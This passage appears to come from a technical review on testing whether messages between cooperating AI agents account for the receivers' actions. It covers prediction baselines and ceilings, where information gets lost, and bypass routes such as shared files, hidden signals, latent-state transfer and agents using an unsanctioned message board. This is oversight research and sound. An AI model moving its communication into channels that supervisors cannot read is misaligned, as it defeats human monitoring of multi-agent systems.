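- When the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods had the same average score on these classes.

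Explicitly telling the observer to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most clearly on texts that were hard to label, such as comments expressing anger, annoyance or neither.

Correct labelling alone cannot explain the score of 70 per cent. An observer that matched all of the classifier's correct decisions and none of its mistakes would score 50 per cent, so this observer must also have matched at least 40 per cent of the mistakes, without having seen any of them. Some of the same texts evidently misled both the observer and the classifier, as may happen with any two language models. Poché and colleagues note that their results do not prove the explanations went unused. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

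The original study tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". An observer can't guess what "Class_0" means from the text, so it has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an empty explanation that only named the predicted class. With the real class names visible, its average score differed from that of no explanation by 0.2 points, which was not significant. With anonymous labels, it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. The observer could learn from the empty explanation that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", and then go back to judging the texts itself.

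A reader may also seem to recover an answer from almost any sentence it is given. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, split models' written reasoning into sentences and gave each model one sentence at a time. On film reviews, GPT-5.4 repeated its original verdict for 98.2 per cent of its sentences. But the prompt also contained the review, so the model could have reached the verdict without the sentence. The figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 96.7 per cent, and in a separate comparison that model was about as accurate without written reasoning. o4-mini's figure was only 1.6 per cent. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would succeed about half the time, so many of its replies may have contained no usable answer.

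### When naming the action is a fault

An explanation that only restates an answer is empty because the observer wanted the reasons for the answer. A message, however, reaches the receiver before the receiver acts and can cause the action. For example, "Edit deletion.py" omits the planner's reasons but may be a perfect instruction.

An experimenter who wants to know what caused the receiver's action should therefore give full credit for a message that names the action. The reader's correct prediction still doesn't prove that the message had any effect, since a message can be sufficient to predict an action without being necessary for it. To find out whether the message had an effect, the experimenter has to replace it and see whether the action changes.

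A message that only names the action is faulty if the test is meant to check whether the team's reasons are visible. A supervisor who reads "edit deletion.py" can predict the edit, but can't judge whether it is sensible or what the executor would do if the file turned out to be fine. A longer message might read "Edit deletion.py, because the error trace ends there". Readers would probably predict the next action equally well from either version, so a test that asks only about the next action cannot measure the value of the added reason.

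In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test language models' explanations. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. An observer then predicted the same model's answer about a patient who differed in one or two details. The observer saw the original answer whether or not it saw the explanation, so an explanation that only repeated the answer could not improve its predictions.

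Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as observers, some of which were also among the 18. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, correcting 11 to 36.5 per cent of their mistakes. But after roughly 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, all five observers predicted wrongly. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped.

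An experimenter could adapt this design to messages by replaying one after changing the executor's local view. Suppose the executor edited deletion.py after receiving the longer message. The experimenter sends the same message again, but now the error trace in the executor's file ends in base.py. The reader, who knows about the original edit and the changed trace, predicts the new action once with the stated reason and once without it. If the reason improves predictions over many exchanges, the messages contain information about what the executor's actions depend on.

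### Baseline and ceiling

For the simpler question of how much a message helps to predict the next action, three scores are enough. Suppose the reader is right 40 per cent of the time without the message (the blind baseline) and 70 per cent with it, and the ceiling is 90 per cent. The message has supplied this share of the attainable gain:

(reader − blind baseline) / (ceiling − blind baseline) = (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 60%

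The prediction gap is the remaining 20 points. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) proposed this ratio, expressed in terms of prediction error, to measure how much of the predictable variation in people's behaviour an economic theory captures. They point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be impressive for forecasting whether a share price will rise but poor for forecasting the Earth's movement, which can be predicted far more accurately. Mayne and colleagues use a similar ratio but assume a ceiling of 100 per cent, which would reduce the share in this example to 50 per cent.

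The blind baseline may be too low if the reader doesn't know which actions are common. If the executor opens the same log file in 60 per cent of its steps, anyone who knew that could score 60 per cent by always predicting that action. The reader's score of 70 per cent would then be only a third of the attainable improvement over that baseline. The experimenter can tell the reader how often each action occurs, or report the reader's improvement over both baselines.

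Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the model makes a mistake, because an observer who only solves the task will get those wrong. For messages, the equivalent is an exchange in which the receiver did something an outsider would not expect from the task. In the earlier weather example, a reader who ignored the planner's message would have wrongly predicted that the receiver would use the weather tool. Adding these cases changes how often each action occurs, so the experimenter should report them separately from the ordinary ones.

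To estimate the ceiling, the experimenter must give the receiver exactly the same input many times and count how often it takes each action. If it edits the file in 90 per cent of these replays and reads it in 10 per cent, the best prediction for that input is always "edit", which is right 90 per cent of the time. Averaging this figure over all the inputs in the test gives the overall ceiling.

It is tempting to use the rate at which two runs agree instead, but that rate is lower:

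0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Using 82 per cent as the ceiling would raise the message's share from 60 to 71 per cent, which overstates the message's contribution. Agreement between runs underestimates the ceiling because it predicts one run from a single other run, which is itself unusual a tenth of the time. The majority of three earlier runs would predict the next one correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine almost 90 per cent.

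A small number of replays can also make the ceiling look too high. If an executor chooses between two actions by coin toss, the more common action makes up 75 per cent of three replays on average, although nobody can expect to predict its choice more than half the time. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this error by finding the best prediction for each input in one part of the data and scoring it on another.

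The method, called *table lookup*, can also show how much of the prediction gap comes from the reader's mistakes. If the planner chooses from a fixed list of messages, the experimenter can group all runs with the same message, whatever the receiver's local view, and find the most common action in each group. Suppose predicting that action is right 75 per cent of the time. A reader with only the message could not be expected to do better, so if the reader scores 70 per cent, its mistakes account for only 5 points of the gap. The other 15 points depend on something outside the message. This calculation needs many runs per message, so it can't be used for most free text.

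The ratio becomes unreliable when the blind baseline is close to the ceiling. If the baseline is 88 per cent and the ceiling is 90, a reader who scores 89 per cent has achieved half of the attainable gain, but a one-point error could change that to none or all of it. In such cases, the experimenter should choose exchanges that are harder to guess or report only the raw scores.

### Shuffled messages

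A message may improve a reader's predictions only because any message from the team contains useful background, such as the names of files the team is working on. To check for this, the experimenter gives the reader a message from a different exchange and scores the prediction against what the receiver did in the original one.

Suppose the reader is right 40 per cent of the time without a message, 70 per cent with the right message and 50 per cent with a shuffled one. Then 10 of the 30 points it gained over the blind baseline may come from what the messages have in common. The control is stricter if the shuffled message comes from another exchange about the same bug, because it then also reveals the task. If the reader does as well with shuffled messages as with the right ones, its predictions don't depend on anything specific to the message.

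The shuffled score should not replace the blind baseline in the formula. A reader that trusts a message naming the wrong file may be right only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent with no message. Subtracting 10 from 70 would attribute 60 points to the right message, but 30 of those points come from the wrong message misleading the reader.

### Log loss beside accuracy

A message can be informative about what the executor will do without making predictions more accurate. Suppose the planner sounds certain in half of the exchanges, and the executor then edits deletion.py 95 per cent of the time. In the other half the planner sounds doubtful, and the executor edits the file 65 per cent of the time. The best guess is always deletion.py, so the reader's accuracy is 80 per cent with or without the message. But the message shows how likely the guess is to be right, so it lowers a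 well-calibrated reader's average log loss from 0.72 to 0.61 bits.

Log loss also exposes overconfidence that accuracy hides. In the earlier example, the executor edited the file the planner named nine times out of ten, and one reader always gave the named file a probability of 99 per cent. Its accuracy was 90 per cent, equal to the ceiling, so by accuracy it achieved the whole of the attainable gain. By log loss, the same formula gives

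(1 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 60%

because the reader's loss was 0.68 bits, against a blind baseline of 1 bit and a ceiling of 0.47. The missing 40 per cent is due entirely to the reader's overconfidence. Hase and colleagues scored right and wrong answers instead of probabilities because T5's probabilities were poorly calibrated. An experimenter who wants to use log loss with such a reader can first adjust its probabilities on a separate set of exchanges.

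Estimating the log-loss ceiling takes more replays than estimating the accuracy ceiling. An executor that departs from its usual action one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of taking the same action in all ten replays. The experimenter would then estimate the lowest possible loss as zero instead of 0.47 bits, and part of the apparent prediction gap would be chance variation in the executor's actions.

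## Gaps that arise inside the receiver

When a reader's score falls short of the ceiling, the experimenter may suspect that the executor knew something the planner had not told it. The suspicion rests on an argument by elimination, which starts from the prediction gap and needs five premises:

1. The reader had the whole message, exactly as the receiver got it.
2. The reader could interpret the message as well as the receiver could.
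3. The experimenter accounted for the local view.
4. The experimenter allowed for the receiver's randomness.
5. The receiver turned what it understood into action in the ordinary way.

If all five are true, something besides the message and the local view must have affected the action, so there was a bypass.

The first four can fail in familiar ways. The system may have shortened the message before delivery while the reader saw it in full, the agents may share a convention the reader doesn't know, the message may refer to a file only the receiver has open, or too few replays may have made the ceiling look too high.

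The fifth premise is easier to overlook because it concerns what the receiver does after understanding the message. "Ordinary" here means what the reader expects, usually that a competent agent will do what the sender asked. But an executor such as GLM-5 may understand an instruction to edit a file and still read the file first, even though it has no outside information.

### Three places where content gets lost

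Xie and colleagues divide the path from the sender's knowledge to the receiver's action into stages. The sender sees a broad context, C, such as a whole repository, and writes a short message, M. The target, Z, is what the receiver needs to know to act correctly, which in their experiments is the right file or tool and the right type of action. The receiver forms its own internal version of the target, written Ẑ, and then acts. With the local view X held fixed, there are three possible losses:

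- *Externalization loss*, I(Z;C|X) − I(Z;M|X), is content from the sender's context that never reached the message.
- *Absorption loss*, I(Z;M|X) − I(Z;Ẑ|X), is content in the message that the receiver did not take up.
- *Action-closure loss*, I(Z;Ẑ|X) − I(Z;A|X), is content that the receiver took up but did not act on.

Adding the three cancels the middle terms and leaves I(Z;C|X) − I(Z;A|X), the total loss between the sender's context and the receiver's action.

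Suppose the context determines which of two files is faulty and whether the executor should read or edit it, and all four combinations are equally likely. The planner then has 2 bits to convey. If the planner names the file but leaves out the action, the externalization loss is 1 bit. If it gives both but the executor misses the action, the absorption loss is 1 bit. If the executor takes in both but always reads a file first, its next action is a read whether it was told to read or edit, so the closure loss is 1 bit.

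An executor that reads when in doubt would behave identically in all three cases, but a reader's predictions would differ. When the planner leaves out the action, the reader can't tell whether to expect a read or an edit. When the planner states the action, the reader confidently expects an edit half of the time, and is wrong whenever it does. Hesitant predictions suggest that the message lacked information, while confident mistakes suggest that the receiver did something unexpected with the message or that there was a bypass.

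The three losses can't distinguish those last two explanations, because the proof that none of them is negative assumes there is no bypass, meaning that each stage can learn about the target only from the stage before it and the local view. An executor that found the right file name in a shared folder could know more about the target than the message contained, which would make the absorption loss negative. A reliably negative loss would be a sign of a bypass, but an experimenter can't easily measure what a language model has internally understood.

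Xie and colleagues count visible errors instead. They treat a wrong target as missing content and a wrong action on the right target as a closure failure. The second category may include some absorption failures, since an executor that names the right file but only reads it may have missed the word "edit". GLM-5 is unlikely to have missed it in the Astropy case, because it mentioned the fix it was going to make after reading.

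### A complete message in an unusable form

Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can contain all the information needed for the right action and still be almost useless to a limited receiver. In a small version of their construction, the context consists of a number from 0 to 9, chosen at random, and a lot of irrelevant material. The right action is "read" for 0 to 4 and "edit" for 5 to 9. The receiver can only compare a number with a fixed cutoff. Given the raw context, a receiver with a cutoff between 4 and 5 is always right.

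The sender now drops the irrelevant material and renumbers the rest:

| Original number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sent | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Right action | read | read | read | read | read | edit | edit | edit | edit | edit |

The message is shorter than the context and loses nothing relevant, because each new number stands for exactly one old number. But even numbers now mean "read" and odd numbers mean "edit", and no cutoff separates odd from even. The best the receiver can do is to read on 0 and edit on everything else, which is wrong for 2, 4, 6 and 8. With 2m numbers instead of ten, the lowest possible error rate is

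(m − 1) / 2m

This is 40 per cent for ten numbers and 49 per cent for a hundred, and it approaches 50 per cent as the range grows.

The theorem is about correct actions, but the example also matters for prediction. Anyone who knew the receiver's cutoff could predict all its actions from the message, so the message is strictly sufficient for what the receiver does. A reader who worked out the odd-and-even rule and assumed the receiver had too would be wrong four times in ten. These errors arise because the reader understands the message better than the receiver does, not because the receiver acts at random or has another source of information. Chu and Shen's deciding agent had a milder limitation when it received the complete manual but too few reasoning tokens to use it.

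Language models can do far more than compare numbers, and their losses were smaller when Xie and colleagues replaced the plain field names and action words in messages with indirect labels that still identified the right target. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark, 6 points on ContextBench (which tests whether agents can find the relevant code in a repository), and 3.5 points on ToolSandbox (a set of tasks with software tools). It did not change on a function-calling benchmark. Wording can therefore affect whether a receiver uses content that is present, but these experiments give no reason to expect errors close to 50 per cent.

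### Eight receivers, one set of messages

To separate the receiver's part in a failure from the sender's, Xie and colleagues gave eight receivers the same stored messages, which DeepSeek-V3.1 had written for ContextBench tasks. Differences in the receivers' results therefore cannot come from what the sender left out.

| Receiver | Right target and action | Right target | Right action, given the right target |
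|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| Llama-70B | 71.4% | 71.4% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% | 70.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 68.5% | 71.7% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5 | 38.2% | 74.1% | 54.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% | 61.3% | 5.3% |

GLM-5 named the right target more often than any other receiver but ranked seventh, because it took the right action in only 55 per cent of those cases. MiniMax-M2.5 named the right target 61 per cent of the time but almost never then took the right action. Larger models were not always better at choosing the action, since the largest Qwen model did slightly worse than the two small ones.

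Small differences in the table mean little because coverage varied between receivers. The last two columns do not always cover the same steps as the first, and multiplying them gives 40.4 per cent for GLM-5 instead of 38.2. Uneven coverage is unlikely to explain the difference between 73 and 4 per cent.

Formatting errors don't explain it either. In a separate replay with messages from GPT-5.4, Xie and colleagues looked only at valid outputs that named the right target. GLM-5 chose the wrong action in 44.5 per cent of these, OpenAI's o3 in 40.8 per cent and MiniMax-M2.5 in 94 per cent. Typically, the receiver explicitly chose to read a file when the benchmark's answer was to edit it. A more permissive parser changed the share of valid outputs by at most 0.2 percentage points.

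Reading a file before editing it is often sensible, and the benchmark counts it as an error only because it labels that step "edit". Xie and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict what the receivers would do, but their results suggest how well a reader would have done. Six of the eight receivers took the right action more than 90 per cent of the time when they had the right target, so the sender had probably asked for that action in most of these cases. If so, a competent reader who took the messages at face value would have been wrong about GLM-5 in nearly half of the cases where it had the right target, and about MiniMax-M2.5 in nearly all of them, even though nothing had bypassed the message.

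Qwen3.5-9B was much easier to predict. In another set of 480 ContextBench steps, with a different sender, a 128-token limit cut off the ends of 404 messages, but all of them kept the action and target fields. The receiver followed both fields in 402 cases. A reader who copied those fields would have predicted the receiver's action correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, even though that action was the right one in only about 75 per cent of these steps.

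Accuracy and predictability may move in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues varied how much of each stored message three OpenAI models saw on 20 difficult ToolSandbox steps, chosen partly because the sender had failed on them. On average, the models were right 88 per cent of the time when they saw four tokens of each message and 25 per cent when they saw up to 128. The most likely explanation is that they followed more of the messages' bad advice as they saw more of it. If so, a reader of the messages would have predicted the models' behaviour better as the models became less accurate.

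Past exchanges would help a reader predict some unusual receivers more than others. Once MiniMax-M2.5 had the right target, it took the right action only 5.3 per cent of the time. A reader who knew this rate would have 0.30 bits of uncertainty about whether it would do so on a given step. GLM-5 took the right action 54.5 per cent of the time, which would leave the reader with 0.99 bits, almost as much as for a coin toss. To predict GLM-5 better, the reader would need to find something in the message or the local view that indicates when it reads first.

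### How much a wrong prediction proves

The strength of a wrong prediction as evidence of a bypass depends on how often the reader is wrong when there is none. Suppose that one exchange in a hundred involves a bypass, and that a bypass makes the reader's prediction wrong half of the time. If e is the reader's error rate in ordinary exchanges, the probability that a wrong prediction came from an exchange with a bypass is

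(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × e)

If a receiver departs from its messages as rarely as Qwen3.5-9B did, e is about 0.5 per cent and the probability is about 50 per cent, so a single wrong prediction would justify an investigation. For a receiver like GLM-5, e might be 45 per cent, which gives a probability of 1.1 per cent, barely above the experimenter's initial 1 per cent.

An experimenter should therefore measure e before drawing conclusions from a gap. This requires exchanges in which a bypass is impossible, for example because the executor runs in an isolated environment that contains only the message and its declared local view. The tasks should resemble those in the real test, because a receiver's behavior can change with the task. Qwen3.5-9B had followed its messages closely on ContextBench. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software repairs, it named the right file about nine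 times in ten without any message, but hardly ever chose to edit it. In each of two 96-step runs, it chose to read 79 times and to run tests 17 times. In a third run, it chose to edit twice.

### Telling a weak message from an odd receiver

Replaying a stored message to several receivers can show where a gap comes from. The experimenter gives the message and the same local view to receivers built on different models, several times each, and compares their actions with the reader's prediction.

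| What happens in the replay | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The receivers take many different actions | The message leaves the action open |
| All the receivers but one take the action the reader predicted | That receiver is unusual |
| The receivers agree with one another but not with the reader | The reader lacks a skill, a convention or part of the local view |
| The original receiver no longer acts as it did in the recorded run | The replay lacks something that affected the original run |

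Only the last result suggests a bypass, and only if the change exceeds the receiver's normal variation between runs. If the original receiver still takes the surprising action when given only the message and its declared local view, the action can be explained without a bypass.

In the ContextBench results, seven of the eight receivers named the wrong target in 26 to 30 per cent of cases. Such similar rates from different models suggest that the messages often named the wrong target or failed to make the right one clear. Only GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 had low rates of correct action, so that fault lies with those two receivers. However, Kim and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

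An experimenter can express a receiver's oddity in bits by treating the identity of the receiver, R, as another piece of information:

I(A;R|M,X)

If one executor always edits the named file and another always reads it, and each handles half of the exchanges, this quantity is 1 bit. Given the local view, the message is sufficient for each executor separately. A reader who doesn't know which executor has the message can predict the file but has to guess whether the executor will edit it or read it. A company may replace the model behind an executor without changing anything else, so the supervisor's reader should be retested after each such change.

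### Messages that pass through several agents

In longer chains, each agent receives one message and writes the next, so content can disappear at every step. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured these losses with short briefs for tasks such as moving software to a new system. Each brief contained twelve facts, including names, deadlines and prohibitions. A model rewrote the complete brief in an assigned format, the next model saw only that version and rewrote it, and so on for six steps. After each step, a strong model that saw only the current message answered twelve questions about the facts. This independent reader recovered facts but did not predict an action.

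When the strong model DeepSeek-v4-flash did the rewriting, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived all six steps in every format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, between 61.2 and 81.7 per cent survived, and the format affected at which steps facts were lost. When the small model wrote in ordinary language and was told to keep every fact, 96.2 per cent survived the first step, but the next five steps lost 14.5 points more. In JSON, a structured data format, with a fixed set of fields, only 80 per cent survived the first step, and the later steps lost a further 4.7 points.

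A supervisor might not notice these losses by looking at the messages, because the small model produced invalid JSON only 1 per cent of the time. In three of the five formats, the share of facts the reader recovered was 3 to 5 points lower than the share found by searching for the original wording. Zeng takes this as a sign that the small model kept words but corrupted the relations between them. For example, a brief might still contain a person's name but no longer give that person's role.

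Zeng also planted an error after the third step, using a program to replace the name of the person responsible for a task with a name that appeared nowhere else in the brief. A second copy of the chain continued unchanged. This was possible in 164 of 200 chains, because the small model had already lost the name in the other 36. The wrong name was still present after the sixth step in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. Nothing else in the brief would have let a later agent work out the right name, so the experiment does not test whether agents correct mistakes they could detect.

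If the last agent in such a chain had to contact the person responsible, it would probably contact the wrong person. A reader with the final message would predict this, but a supervisor who had read only the original brief would not, and might conclude that the agent got the name from outside the channel. An experimenter testing a chain should therefore collect separate predictions based on the first message and the last. If readers can predict the action from the last message but not from the first, the relevant change is somewhere in the logged messages, and the experimenter can look for the step where it happened.

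The strong model's near-perfect copying is probably a best case. Zeng cites a much worse result from Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. Zeng attributes this to agents in such pipelines transforming the content instead of copying it. When the strong model was asked to analyse each brief before rewriting it, about as many facts survived, but a program removed the analysis before passing the brief on, so the agents were still copying. A planner that turns a bug report into an instruction has to decide what to leave out, and those decisions are the most likely way for a chain to lose something the last agent needs.

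### Changes that the next action does not reveal

A message may also affect a receiver in ways that the receiver's next action doesn't show. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, in which one or two agents tried to persuade the rest to support or oppose a policy. The other agents saw a limited feed of posts and had options such as replying, reposting, liking a post or doing nothing. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every receiver a multiple-choice question about the policy and used the model's probabilities for the seven options to place the receiver's stance on a scale from 0 to 1.

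With two opposing persuaders, each additional post a receiver saw directly from the supporter was associated with a small rise in the receiver's stance, and each one from the opponent with a small fall. This held for all four models tested. Over ten rounds, it adds up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 and a fall of 0.22 to 0.32. These associations do not prove that the posts caused the changes, because an agent's place in the network determined both its initial stance and much of what it saw. With a single persuader, the associations were close to zero and had no consistent direction.

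Receivers rarely put such changes into words. Explicit reversals of opinion appeared in 0.18 per cent of their messages and hardened opinions in 0.11 per cent, although 12.4 per cent contained some softening. Their actions also revealed little. In the networks with one persuader, receivers built on GPT-4.1 liked a post 76 to 80 per cent of the time, whether they had seen the persuader's posts directly or through other agents. GPT-4o receivers varied more. They commented 49 per cent of the time and reposted 5 per cent of the time after direct exposure, compared with 43 and 13 per cent after indirect exposure.

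A reader could therefore predict most of GPT-4.1's actions by always guessing "like", without reading any posts. The posts might be more useful for predicting the receiver's next answer to the question about the policy.

If a receiver's stance shifts over several rounds and it then reposts something it would have ignored at the start, a reader who has only the latest post cannot predict the repost. The cause may be in posts from earlier rounds, including some that reached the receiver through agents with no instructions to persuade anyone. For all four models, each additional exposure to the opponent's posts through other agents also went with a small fall in the receiver's stance. Before treating a surprising action in such a network as evidence of a bypass, the experimenter has to give the reader the receiver's whole feed, round by round, and not just the persuaders' posts.

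## Information that reaches the receiver by another route

Once an experimenter has ruled out explanations inside the receiver, the likely cause of a prediction gap is information that bypassed the message. It can travel through shared files or memory, traces in the environment, earlier conversation, or internal states passed directly between models. Shared training and prompts can also make a receiver do what the sender intended without anything passing between them.

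Shared files are the simplest route. In one project, several copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked in parallel, in separate containers but with access to one code repository (InfoQ, 2026). An agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a common folder. Anthropic explains that if two agents tried to claim the same one, the repository's synchronization forced the second to pick another. The engineer had not yet built any other way for the agents to communicate, so anyone looking for messages between them would have found none. Agents can also open a route that nobody planned. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

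A trace is a change that one agent makes while working and another agent notices. The Claude agents merged one another's code changes before submitting their own, so each worked on files the others had already changed. An executor told to "continue with the bug" may go straight to running tests because another agent has already repaired deletion.py, while a reader who has only the message would expect it to edit the code.

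Earlier conversation is a bypass only if the experimenter has counted it as part of neither the message nor the receiver's local view. For example, a newcomer cannot interpret a nickname for a tangram that two partners agreed on earlier, because the newcomer missed that conversation. Internal states and common training are harder to classify.

### Unreadable is not the same as absent

A reader may fail because the information never passed through the message or because the reader couldn't extract it. The planner's code "K4" for deletion.py and a manual packed into hexadecimal are examples of the second case, since both are in the message. Any signals that agents deliberately hide in ordinary-looking messages are also unreadable content, because the receiver gets them through the message.

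The experimenter can tell the two apart with the replay described earlier, in which the receiver gets only the stored message and its declared local view. If the receiver still acts as it did originally, the reader missed something in the message or the local view.

Whether internal states count as a bypass depends on which channel the experimenter is testing. Suppose a planner sends a readable sentence together with a block of numbers from its own computation. The numbers are a bypass if the experimenter is testing only the sentence, but if the test covers everything the planner sent, they are a part of the message that people can't read. A supervisor who logs only the text therefore needs to find the missing channel, while one who logs both needs a way to decode the numbers.

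### The same choice without a message

Agents built on similar models often make the same choice without consulting each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players could not communicate. One instruction told them to pick an answer, another to guess what a partner would choose, and a third to try to match the partner.

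The score starts from the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If seven of ten players choose one answer and three choose another, that probability is

(7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 53%

Aharon and colleagues multiply it by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. With four options, the ten players would score 2.1.

The models agreed more than people did when told only to pick an answer. Their advantage narrowed when the players had to anticipate or match a partner, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family agreed substantially more, because their answers varied less. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list.

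A planner and an executor could agree in the same way. If both run the same model and see the same list of files, the executor may open the file the planner privately preferred, even though the planner's message never named it. The executor would have opened that file whatever the planner preferred, so no information had to pass between them, though an experimenter who compared the planner's private notes with the executor's action might suspect a hidden channel. Shared training is therefore a habit of the receiver, like GLM-5's tendency to read before editing, and not a bypass. A shared prompt is part of the local view, and becomes a bypass only if the experimenter forgets to declare it.

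#### Ten agents and one bit of feedback

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups that could coordinate only through a shared result. Ten agents each proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages, and they didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, every agent learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

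Agents that all follow the same rule usually get stuck. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. If everyone guesses 13, the total is 130, and if everyone guesses 14, it is 140. The group succeeds only if its members guess differently, such as when three guess 13 and seven guess 14. Riedl simulated agents that mechanically guessed the midpoint of the remaining range, and they generally solved the task only when the target was divisible by the group size.

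Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only advice to guess the midpoint and rely on the group's feedback. The second added a fictional personality for each agent, and the third added both a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

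To look for coordination, Riedl divided the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ;T) = unique to i + unique to j + redundant + synergistic

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the current guesses, expressed as deviations from an equal share of the target, and T is the pair of next guesses. Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, the information two coin tosses give about their exclusive-or is purely synergistic, since neither toss alone reveals anything about the result.

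About 32 per cent of groups had significant synergy: 37 per cent with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personalities, and 18 per cent with the instruction to think about others. Riedl also measured how much information three agents' current guesses gave about the group's next error. After corrections, this was clearly above zero only in groups told to think about others, even though they had significant synergy least often. Agents in those groups also differed most consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that this prompt turned collections of agents into coordinated groups.

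The results depend on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the groups with the mechanical midpoint guessers, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). With a simpler correction for trends over time, those groups showed no significant synergy (p = 0.991), while the other two conditions did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) emphasizes Riedl's finding that performance improved only when synergy and redundancy were both present. That finding is an association within the experiment, and the prompt that produced the most coordinated groups did not significantly increase their success.

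The agents in this game sent no messages, but each guess changed the total, which could change the feedback that everyone saw. While a game continued, that feedback gave each agent at most 1 bit per round. An experimenter who recorded only messages would see the agents adjust to one another without any messages to explain it. If the experimenter declared the feedback as part of each agent's local view, it would not count as a bypass.

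### What internal states carry

*Beyond tokens* reviews 18 methods, published by 15 July 2026, for passing internal states between language models. They differ mainly in what the sender transmits:

- An *embedding* is the list of numbers that stands for a word fragment at the model's input. A sender can transmit a weighted average of many embeddings, which preserves alternatives it would lose by choosing one word.
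- A *hidden state* is the output of one of the model's layers and reflects some of the processing the model has done on the text so far.
- A *key-value cache* is the model's stored working memory of every fragment it has processed, at every layer. A receiver that gets the cache can continue as if it had read the sender's context itself.

The cache is the most serious problem for a reader of messages. If a planner has read an entire repository and passes its cache to the executor, the executor may act on any file in the repository, even one that the accompanying text doesn't mention. Hidden states can also replace text entirely. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents a system in which a small trained component rescales the sender's hidden states. The receiver's input then contains these states between two markers, where words would normally go.

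Hidden states have far more room than text. *Beyond tokens* puts the limit for one word fragment at 15 to 17 bits and the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000, though most of that capacity may hold nothing the receiver uses. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examines a team of four agents that passed hidden states while working on maths, science and programming problems. The states identified the task and the agent's role almost perfectly, but most of the available space was effectively unused, and the agents' states were highly redundant with one another. The states also contained information about whether the answer was correct, but this was equally present when a single agent worked alone. The paper attributes most of the apparent richness to the underlying model rather than to collaboration.

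Experiments that remove the transfer are consistent with this for some tasks. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* introduced LatentMAS, in which each agent reasons in hidden states and passes its working memory to the next, and reported better accuracy than text-based teams. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing the transfer between agents did not hurt performance on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and sometimes improved it. On programming, agents using the transfer did better than a single agent, but agents communicating in text did much better still.

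Sometimes an agent sends its hidden state along with a readable message, which is close to the situation a message-sufficiency test has to detect. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, divided the evidence for each question among several specialist agents. Each specialist wrote a short readable statement and passed it, along with its whole cache, to a coordinator, which answered the question. On 65 questions, the coordinator was exactly right 33.8 per cent of the time with the caches and 23.1 per cent with only the statements. That difference could be due to chance (95 per cent interval −1.5 to 23.1 points), but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark the same model scored 45.0 per cent with caches and 24.4 per cent with statements.

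Brito and Baquero also left out one specialist at a time. Of 21 questions that the coordinator had answered correctly with the caches, it got 10 wrong when a particular specialist was left out. Because the models always chose their most probable output, repeating the main runs gave identical answers, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for these errors. But leaving out a specialist removes everything it contributed. To find out what the cache adds to the readable statement, an experimenter would have to keep the statement and replace only the cache.

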